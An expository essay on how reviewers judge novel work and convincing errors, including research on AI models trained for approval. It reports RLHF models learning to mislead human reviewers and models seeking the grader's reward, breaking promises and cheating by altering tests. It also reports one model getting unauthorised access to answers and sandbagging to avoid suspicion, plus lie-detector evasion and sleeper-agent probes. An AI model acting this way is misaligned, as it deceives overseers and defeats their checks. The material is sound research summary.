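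Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found that more novel papers were more likely to be accepted. They obtained review files for the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and for 47 physical science journals. They measured a paper's novelty by how rarely other papers cite the same pairs of journals together. The most novel fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, and the average rate was 32%.

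Conventional elements helped even more. The most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* went against this pattern. A paper can score highly on both novelty and conventionality by making one unusual connection within a familiar literature, because novelty depends on the rarest pairings in its reference list and conventionality on the typical ones. Reviewers showed no strong preference either way. Much of the preference for novelty came from editors. Among papers that reviewers at *Cell* were equally enthusiastic about, editors accepted the most novel ones 18.1 points more often.

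The study's main weakness is missing papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly needed a published version to calculate a paper's novelty, and they lacked about half of the papers that *Cell* had rejected. For the physical science journals, they could use only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. If highly novel papers were especially likely to be missing after a rejection, the remaining sample would make the journals look more favorable to novelty than they were. The researchers also had the submitted manuscripts for some *Cell* papers, and novelty measured from those manuscripts predicted acceptance too. They think severe distortion is unlikely.

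Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers usually appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. This seems to contradict Teplitskiy and colleagues, but published papers alone cannot show whether higher-impact journals rejected the work or never received it. Wang and Veugelers also found that novel papers take longer to gain recognition, so early citation counts would understate how many good ones a journal rejected.

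### Why proposals and papers fare differently

Grant evaluators and journal editors may treat novelty differently without either group being biased. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, in which reviewers value work that changes what people believe. A hypothesis can only do that if people doubt it beforehand. A finished paper has results that can overcome this doubt, but a grant proposal does not.

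Suppose a reviewer puts the odds that a hypothesis is true at 1 to 9. A study proposed to test it will probably fail, so the reviewer may reasonably prefer to fund something safer. If someone funds it anyway and gets a result 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the odds rise to 20 to 9, or a probability of 69%. The paper now reports something both probable and surprising, so the same unbiased reviewer who rejected the proposal would later accept the paper.

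Selection may widen the difference, because researchers whose novel projects failed may have nothing to submit. People can also judge a research idea differently after somebody carries it out. Teplitskiy and colleagues add that bias may be stronger early in a project, when reviewers are most uncertain. The available data cannot separate these explanations, but they do suggest that a reviewer should ask for a small trial before rejecting an unfamiliar plan, because proposals lack the results that finished papers have.

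Neither study measured how surprising a paper's conclusion was. A paper can use ordinary keywords and cite the usual journals, yet report something its readers believe is impossible.

### Quasicrystals

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots, which meant the atoms were arranged regularly. But the spots formed rings of ten, and crystallographers had a proof that no crystal could produce such a pattern.

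The proof assumes that a crystal consists of one unit repeated at equal intervals. If turning the crystal through an angle $\theta$ leaves it looking the same, the turn must carry every point of the repeating grid onto another grid point. One can then write the rotation as a table of whole numbers, and the sum along the table's diagonal must also be whole. For a rotation in a plane, that sum is

$$2\cos\theta$$

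which is a whole number only for a full turn, a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth. A fifth of a turn gives 0.618 and a tenth gives 1.618.

Other scientists had a good alternative explanation. Ordinary crystals sometimes grow together at an angle, which crystallographers call twinning, and their combined pattern can imitate a forbidden symmetry. Because twinning was common, it seemed more likely than a new kind of solid. Shechtman tested the idea by taking patterns from much smaller areas, where he should have been able to see individual twins, and found none. His group leader nevertheless asked him to leave the group, and the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected the paper he wrote with Ilan Blech. *Physical Review Letters* published a shorter version, with John Cahn and Denis Gratias as coauthors, in November 1984.

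Other laboratories soon reproduced the pattern, which ruled out a careless measurement, but twinned crystals would have given the same pattern in every laboratory. Two other developments did more to answer the objection. Within weeks of the paper, the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt described arrangements that are perfectly ordered but never repeat, and calculated that such a structure would produce spots like Shechtman's. The old proof was still valid, but it did not apply to a solid without a repeating unit. In 1987, researchers in France and Japan grew samples large enough for X-ray diffraction, the method crystallographers trusted most, and many of the remaining sceptics accepted the result.

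Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, opposed quasicrystals until he died in 1994. He proposed that they were twinned ordinary crystals with hundreds of atoms in each repeating unit. By the time he died, the International Union of Crystallography had changed its definition of a crystal so that it no longer required repetition. Shechtman received the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering quasicrystals.

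### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Strong players make this kind of move nearer the edge, because on the fifth line it usually lets the opponent secure too much territory underneath. The English-language commentator Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. His co-commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, could not tell whether it was good or bad.

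AlphaGo used a neural network trained on human games to predict what a person would play. The network gave move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because it also explored how the game might continue and estimated who would win from the resulting positions. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, was surprised at first, then began to see how the stone worked with AlphaGo's others and called the move beautiful.

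AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that the move was good, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and would probably have won this one with an ordinary move. Professionals had better evidence once they could examine how the stone affected the rest of the board.

In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant and unexpected move, the 78th, and AlphaGo answered badly. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances fell only several moves later. It then played a series of strange moves that were poor, and it lost. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo when its moves looked wrong would have misjudged those moves three days later.

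### Legibility and its cost

A correct solution is *legible* to the extent that a reviewer can follow it and see that it is correct. Shechtman's critics could follow his measurement but had no theory that made sense of it. The Go commentators saw a move without the calculations behind it. An author who aims only for the best solution has no reason to make it easy to follow, and training an AI system only to get right answers can make its solutions harder to follow.

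In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train models from the GPT-4 family to write legible solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, estimated whether each was correct. *Completeness* requires the prover to give correct solutions that the verifier accepts. *Soundness* requires the verifier to reject incorrect solutions, including those written to fool it. A false acceptance is a failure of soundness, and a false rejection is a failure of completeness.

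Training went in rounds. The verifier first learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, a new verifier also learned from these solutions, so the sneaky prover had to make subtler errors.

People then had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. They had become slower and less accurate as one prover was trained only for correct answers. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate over the training rounds, even though only the small AI verifier had taken part in the training. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and more of them were correct. But it still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss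 Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other prover's at 80%.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. It became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth as much, and the solutions were hard to follow when the verifier was as large as the prover. The sneaky solutions may also have become harder for people to judge, since people's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but this evidence comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed.

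Later work suggests that this loss of accuracy is avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to find the answer, and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator's versions 56.9%, while an ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. All the models were small, and the study did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so readers still need a way to reject a clear explanation of a wrong answer.

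In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar trade-off in models not trained for legibility. They collected 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 open models, gave two weaker models progressively longer parts of each, and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, so a model can be both accurate and helpful. Its reasoning was long and repetitive, which a human reader might find tiring.

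This measure covers only reasoning that reached the right answer, so it cannot show whether a weaker model would notice a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tested that separately. They found that models with more helpful reasoning were also somewhat easier for weak models to check on mathematics and logic. The effect was smaller on factual questions.

### Old work that passes as new

Work that seems new to a reviewer may already exist. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested this with 50 research documents written by AI. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel AI-written research ideas seemed. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to assume that a document might be copied and to look for its source. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either matched an existing method step by step or borrowed substantially from earlier work, and the researchers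 who wrote the earlier papers checked the matches. Another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work.

With only 50 documents, the true rate of extensive copying could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. The copied documents did not credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching them because the wording was new. Such copying need not be deliberate, but the copied documents were hollow as original research, even where the method was sound.

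The more thorough the search for a proposal's source, the more reassuring it is to find none. Suppose 24% of a set of proposals are copies. If a quick search would find the source of 30% of the copies, a proposal for which it finds no source still has an 18% chance of being one. If a specialist's search would find 90%, the chance falls to 3%. Not recognizing an idea is the weakest evidence that it is original, because the reviewer has searched only their own memory.

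Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, made the same mistake in October 2025, when he wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, but Weil had taken it to mean that none existed.

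The literature search was still useful because it found papers that the keeper of the list had missed. Problem 339, for example, had been solved about twenty years earlier. When a reviewer finds an earlier published proof, the new solution is not original, but it is more likely to be correct because other mathematicians have already had a chance to check the result. This helps a reviewer who needs a working answer, but it makes the solution weaker evidence that an AI system can make discoveries.

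## How selection for approval produces convincing errors

A wrong solution has often survived earlier judgments by the time a reviewer sees it. A researcher may have drafted several arguments and kept the one that colleagues liked, or a company may have trained a language model by rewarding answers that people approved. Selecting for approval filters out most of the errors that people notice, so the errors that remain are mainly ones that people miss, even if the author didn't intend to mislead anyone.

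Suppose an author produces 1,000 candidate solutions to a hard problem. Of these, 100 are correct, and the reviewer approves 80% of them. Another 850 have visible faults, and the reviewer approves 2% of them. The remaining 50 have hidden faults, and the reviewer approves 90% of them. Solutions with hidden faults can be approved more often than correct ones because a correct unfamiliar solution may need an awkward step that puts the reviewer off, while a wrong one can skip it.

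The reviewer approves 80 correct solutions, 17 with visible faults and 45 with hidden faults. Solutions with hidden faults make up under 6% of the wrong candidates (50 of 900) but 73% of the wrong candidates the reviewer approves (45 of 62).

Approval is still informative at this stage, since 56% of the approved solutions are correct, compared with 10% of the candidates. But the author may learn from which solutions are approved. Training, for instance, makes a language model more likely to produce answers like those that earned a reward. Suppose each new batch of 1,000 solutions contains each kind in the same proportions as the approved solutions from the previous batch.

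| Rounds of selection | Correct | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Share of all solutions approved | Share of wrong solutions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 56% | 12% | 32% | 74% | 66% |
| 2 | 61% | 0.3% | 39% | 84% | 89% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 85% | 90% |
| 20 | 16% | 0% | 84% | 88% | 90% |

The reviewer's standards stay the same, but the false acceptance rate rises from 7% to 66% after one round. The likelihood ratio of an approval falls from about 12 to 1.2, and after two rounds the reviewer approves wrong solutions slightly more often than correct ones. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would see steady improvement even as the share of correct solutions fell.

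That fall depends on the assumption that solutions with hidden faults win approval more often than correct ones. If the reviewer approved 95% of correct solutions, correct solutions would gradually replace most of the wrong ones. But the false acceptance rate would still climb to about 90%, because nearly all the remaining wrong solutions would have hidden faults. Training for approval can therefore make an author right more often while making its remaining errors harder to catch. Those errors may also resemble one another, since the reviewer missed them all because of the same weakness.

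The winner's curse in published research comes from the same kind of selection, and it occurs even if every researcher involved is honest.

### A test on human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the first direct test of whether ordinary training for approval makes a model's errors more convincing to people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The study's models were small even then, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

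The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

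Having people score every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues scored answers automatically. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about passages like those in the task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of about 34.

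| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

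False acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setting and 18.3 in programming, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The comparison of wrong answers covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. The reviewers did not try less hard, either. In the first setting, they used the full three minutes on the passages but still did worse than chance. In programming, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

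Wen and colleagues then read the reviewers' explanations to see what had changed. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, the model's arguments were consistent, its quotations seemed to fit, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about the finances of academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the reviewer cited as a reason to agree.

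Wrong programs became more complex and less modular, which made them harder to read. They also contained fewer of the common slips that reviewers look for first. Reviewers therefore relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. One reviewer was certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. No one had told the model to write obscure code, but faults are harder to find in obscure code, so faulty programs written that way were more likely to be approved.

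In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report rewarding correctness itself, meaning the right answer to a question or a program that passed every test. Accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate rose much less than under training for approval. In question answering, the reward covered only the answer, not the explanation, and reviewers often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that people became worse at judging a model's solutions as it was trained only for correct answers. Training can therefore improve either correctness or approval without improving the other.

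Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). An earlier probe had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. On the model trained for approval, a similar probe did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had an internal state that marked the flawed code as different, while the model trained for approval may have had no internal state that marked its program as wrong. If so, a detector that works on deliberately trained deception could miss most errors that arise from selection for approval.

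### How much the training setup explains

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training for question answering, the code cut each passage to a short opening portion. They had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the short ones lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Since the language model usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, the language model could increase its reward only by sounding better.

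Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

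Wen and colleagues said the information was missing by design, because human evaluators often have limited information too. This is a better reason to limit the reward model's information than the language model's, because a developer would normally give the language model the passage it had to write about.

The rerun shows that training for approval can greatly improve accuracy when the author can find the right answer. It does not show whether people would have found the 28% of answers that were still wrong more convincing than before, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Accuracy can rise while wrong answers become more convincing, as happens in the first round of the worked example. The programming result is less affected, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged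 dense code. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the original experiment greatly exaggerates the effect.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers now rely less on human approval and more on automatic graders, such as tests that a program must pass. An author can learn to exploit a particular grader's blind spots, as in the programs above. It can also learn, more generally, to work out what a grader rewards and do that. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

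Reward-seeking is hard to see because a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Stating a conflict between them in the prompt does not work well, since the model may recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They trained one copy on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewarded one way of writing code and the developer or users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If both copies write code the way they were taught the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking in that setting.

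They applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The later snapshots sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding tests. Preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

A further experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often the model broke its promise.

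| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the belief that finishing was rewarded did not create the dishonesty. A different belief about the grader removed most of it. A reviewer who saw the model keep its promise 91% of the time would learn little about what it would do under a grader that rewarded something else. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

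To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by altering the tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less strongly, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. These results give the method some support, but the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. The extra training might also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

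The paper gathers less systematic evidence from newer models. METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Awareness of a grader does not prove that a model is trying to please it, but Mythos Preview's behaviour shows that a model can shape its work to what a reviewer would find believable.

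### Lie detectors in the training signal

One remedy is to give the people who judge a model's answers a lie detector. The model may then learn to be honest, or it may learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful response and a response that contradicts the facts. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. According to the background facts, the app showed unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive response denies any incident.

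Their detector was a probe that had learned from a small labelled share of the examples. An expert judged any response it flagged, while a cheaper judge, who tended to prefer lies, handled the rest. Cundy and Gleave simulated both judges with a formula. A lie that escaped the detector was worth 2 points, a truthful response 1, and a lie that the detector caught −1. The chance that the judge preferred the lie was

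$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

where $R$ is the number of points. This gives 73% for a lie that the detector missed and 12% for one that it caught. With a detector that catches 65% of lies, the judges would favour the truthful response about two times in three.

How honest the models became depended on how they learned from these labels. Some models generated many answers of their own and learned from a reward model's scores. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, these models deceived in more than 85% of their responses, nearly always without triggering the detector used in training. Other models learned only from the prepared pairs of responses, and they deceived in less than 25% of their responses at realistic detection rates. Lies that escaped the detector were a minority in the data, like the 50 hidden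 faults among the 1,000 solutions, but a model that could explore could find and repeat them.

Even models that explored became mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, probably because too few went undetected for the reward model to learn that they were rewarded. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the starting model brought deception down towards zero. This protection depends on the starting model already being honest, as these models largely were. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training, so that developers can check whether the model has adapted to the training detector.

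Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with much larger models at FAR.AI, which also ran the original study. Their detectors caught 99% of the lies in the prepared data. After training, 34% of responses from a model with one billion parameters were undetected lies, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. These figures use a fixed detection threshold different from the one used in training, so they can't be compared directly with the detector's 1% miss rate. Even so, a detection rate measured on prepared lies is a poor guide to how many lies will escape detection once a model has trained on the detector's results.

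Hollinsworth and colleagues found that lying fell with model size because the larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began. This offset the effect of their reward models, which at lower detection rates reproduced the cheap judge's preference for undetected lies more accurately than smaller ones did. The study included few experiments at the largest size and no models that write out their reasoning.

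Detectors could also easily flag truthful responses just because they were unlike the text the detectors had been trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on MASK, the test set whose labels Smith and colleagues had questioned, and used them on the original task. The resulting models were about as honest as before, but the detectors wrongly flagged many more truthful responses. For Qwen, a family of Chinese models, a detector trained on matching data caught 90% of lies and flagged 1.9% of truthful responses, while detectors trained on MASK flagged between 43% and 67% of truthful responses. The matching detector was about 47 times as likely to flag a lie as a truthful response, and the others were at most about twice as likely.

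## What people can read from tone, detail and explanation

Reviewers can rarely inspect an author's internal activations and usually have only the finished account, and sometimes a person presenting it. Psychologists have long studied how well people can tell from such evidence whether someone is lying. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) describes the usual experiment. Volunteers, typically college students, make truthful or deliberately false statements, and others watch recordings and decide which are which.

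*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. Those two rates give a $d'$ of about 0.2, compared with 1.1 for the reviewer who accepted 80% of correct plans and 40% of wrong ones.

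Few people, if any, are much better than others at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual judge scored about 75%, no higher than the top score expected if all the judges had guessed. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. They also found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy, so a reviewer's certainty that someone is lying is little evidence that they are.

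One reason people struggle to spot lies is that they look for the wrong signs. People everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact, but studies of liars have not found that they do (Levine, 2018). A more important reason is that liars and truth tellers behave very similarly. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which the median difference between the two groups was a tenth of a standard deviation. Someone relying on such a cue to tell one liar from one truth teller would be right about 53% of the time. Adding more weak cues has not helped much. After the attacks of September 2001, a $900 million US programme trained airport staff to screen passengers for 92 cues, and Verschuere and colleagues report that training of this kind has had limited success.

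An author can change the tone of a written report without changing its content. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite persuasive news articles, social media posts and forum comments, then tested how well language models could recognise the results as persuasive. Their score combines the share of persuasive texts that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. The score rose by about 5% when the rewriting made the persuasion stronger, and fell by about 20% when it kept the meaning but made the persuasion subtler. The study tested detection of persuasion, not falsehood, and did not test human readers. But an author can evidently remove a pushy tone on request, so a measured tone is little reassurance.

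### Checkable detail

Verschuere and colleagues tried having judges ignore everything except one good cue. Their material included short written alibis from students who had either truthfully described their last 15 minutes on campus or had just carried out a mock theft of an exam and pretended to have been there as ordinary students. One group of judges rated how truthful each alibi was, using any signs they liked. Another group rated only how detailed it was, and a third rated only how *verifiable* it was. An activity counted as verifiable if a camera would have recorded it, a document such as a card payment would show it, or an identifiable witness was present. A liar who names a witness risks having someone ask that witness. Trained coders had counted an average of 8.3 verifiable details in the true alibis and 3.5 in the false ones.

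In two experiments with 338 judges, average ratings of truthfulness were nearly the same for true and false alibis (27 and 25 on a scale from −100 to 100). Ratings of detail averaged 37 for true alibis and 15 for false ones, and ratings of verifiability differed by a similar amount. The researchers then averaged the ratings of each alibi, found the best cut-off in one experiment and applied it in the other. Cut-offs based on detail or verifiability classified 65–70% of the alibis correctly, compared with 50–52% for truthfulness. Detail and verifiability, each used alone, had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.75, about as good as the human forecasts of which scientific claims would replicate. A single reviewer would probably do worse, because averaging over many judges removes much of the noise.

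The method also did well in live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 people, rated the detail in each account out of ten, and accepted anyone who scored six or more. They accepted 91% of the truth tellers and 33% of the liars, though only 21 people lied.

The advice to ignore all other cues has weaker support. In the last of the nine studies, judges who used only detail were right 66% of the time, and those who also considered three other cues were right 59% of the time. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people and found a much smaller gap, 67% against 64%. Without an explicit rule for turning ratings of detail into verdicts, judges who used only detail were right 62% of the time, slightly less often than those who used four cues. Every group considered detail and beat the usual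 54%, so the replication supports using detail more than it supports ignoring the other cues.

Detail helped distinguish truth tellers from liars in these studies partly because it was hard to invent. The liars were following an experimenter's instructions, while the truth tellers had a recent event to remember. Verschuere and colleagues warn that liars with more at stake may add details to seem credible. A language model can do this easily. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval, for example, convinced a reviewer with made-up statistics. The studies also didn't test proofs or plans, which aren't accounts of remembered events.

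The judges never checked any of the details they rated. Checking matters most when an author can invent details freely. Suppose 90% of genuine reports and 90% of fabricated ones cite a source for their main claim. The presence of a citation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell the two apart. If the cited source supports the claim in 95% of the genuine reports and 10% of the fabricated ones, finding that support has a likelihood ratio of 9.5.

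### Advisers that were always wrong

Reviewers often question the author, and they may deal with the same author many times. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI adviser that misleads them. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was always OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary.

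In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's original view on the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
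|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the last two rows, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The 67% are therefore people who gave up a correct answer after an adviser with a perfect record disagreed, even though they had been about 95% confident in that answer on average. Feedback taught participants which advisers had been reliable, but it did not protect them when a reliable adviser started to mislead them.

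Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% could be chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers. Even with feedback, 61% of unsure participants followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Some of them would have switched anyway, since Jones and colleagues estimate that uncertainty alone would produce a switching rate of about 40% on these questions.

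The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. In the first conversation, before participants had a track record to judge by, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Trust in the models started high and fell when feedback exposed errors.

In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, they correctly reported that the always-right adviser had made fewer false statements than the others, yet they followed all three about equally. Even participants who got feedback could not tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or misleading them on purpose. On a seven-point scale, they rated the never-right adviser 5.7 for honest error and 5.9 for deliberate deception.

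Most of Jones and colleagues' participants were students at one university, and none were paid for correct answers. A reviewer with more at stake might be more careful. The exact rates are also specific to the models and questions tested. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 language models. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight most reliable tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

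### When an explanation helps

The third experiment also measured how much the adviser's arguments mattered. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a line claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons. On the fifth question, where that answer was always wrong, 17% of these participants adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

But a conversation can also expose a bad argument to someone who knows enough. The first four questions in this experiment were ones that participants had answered confidently, correctly or not. Among those who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, 81% switched to its answer when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When participants saw only the one-line answer, the figures were 25% and 32%, so correct answers were more persuasive than wrong ones only when the adviser had to defend them.

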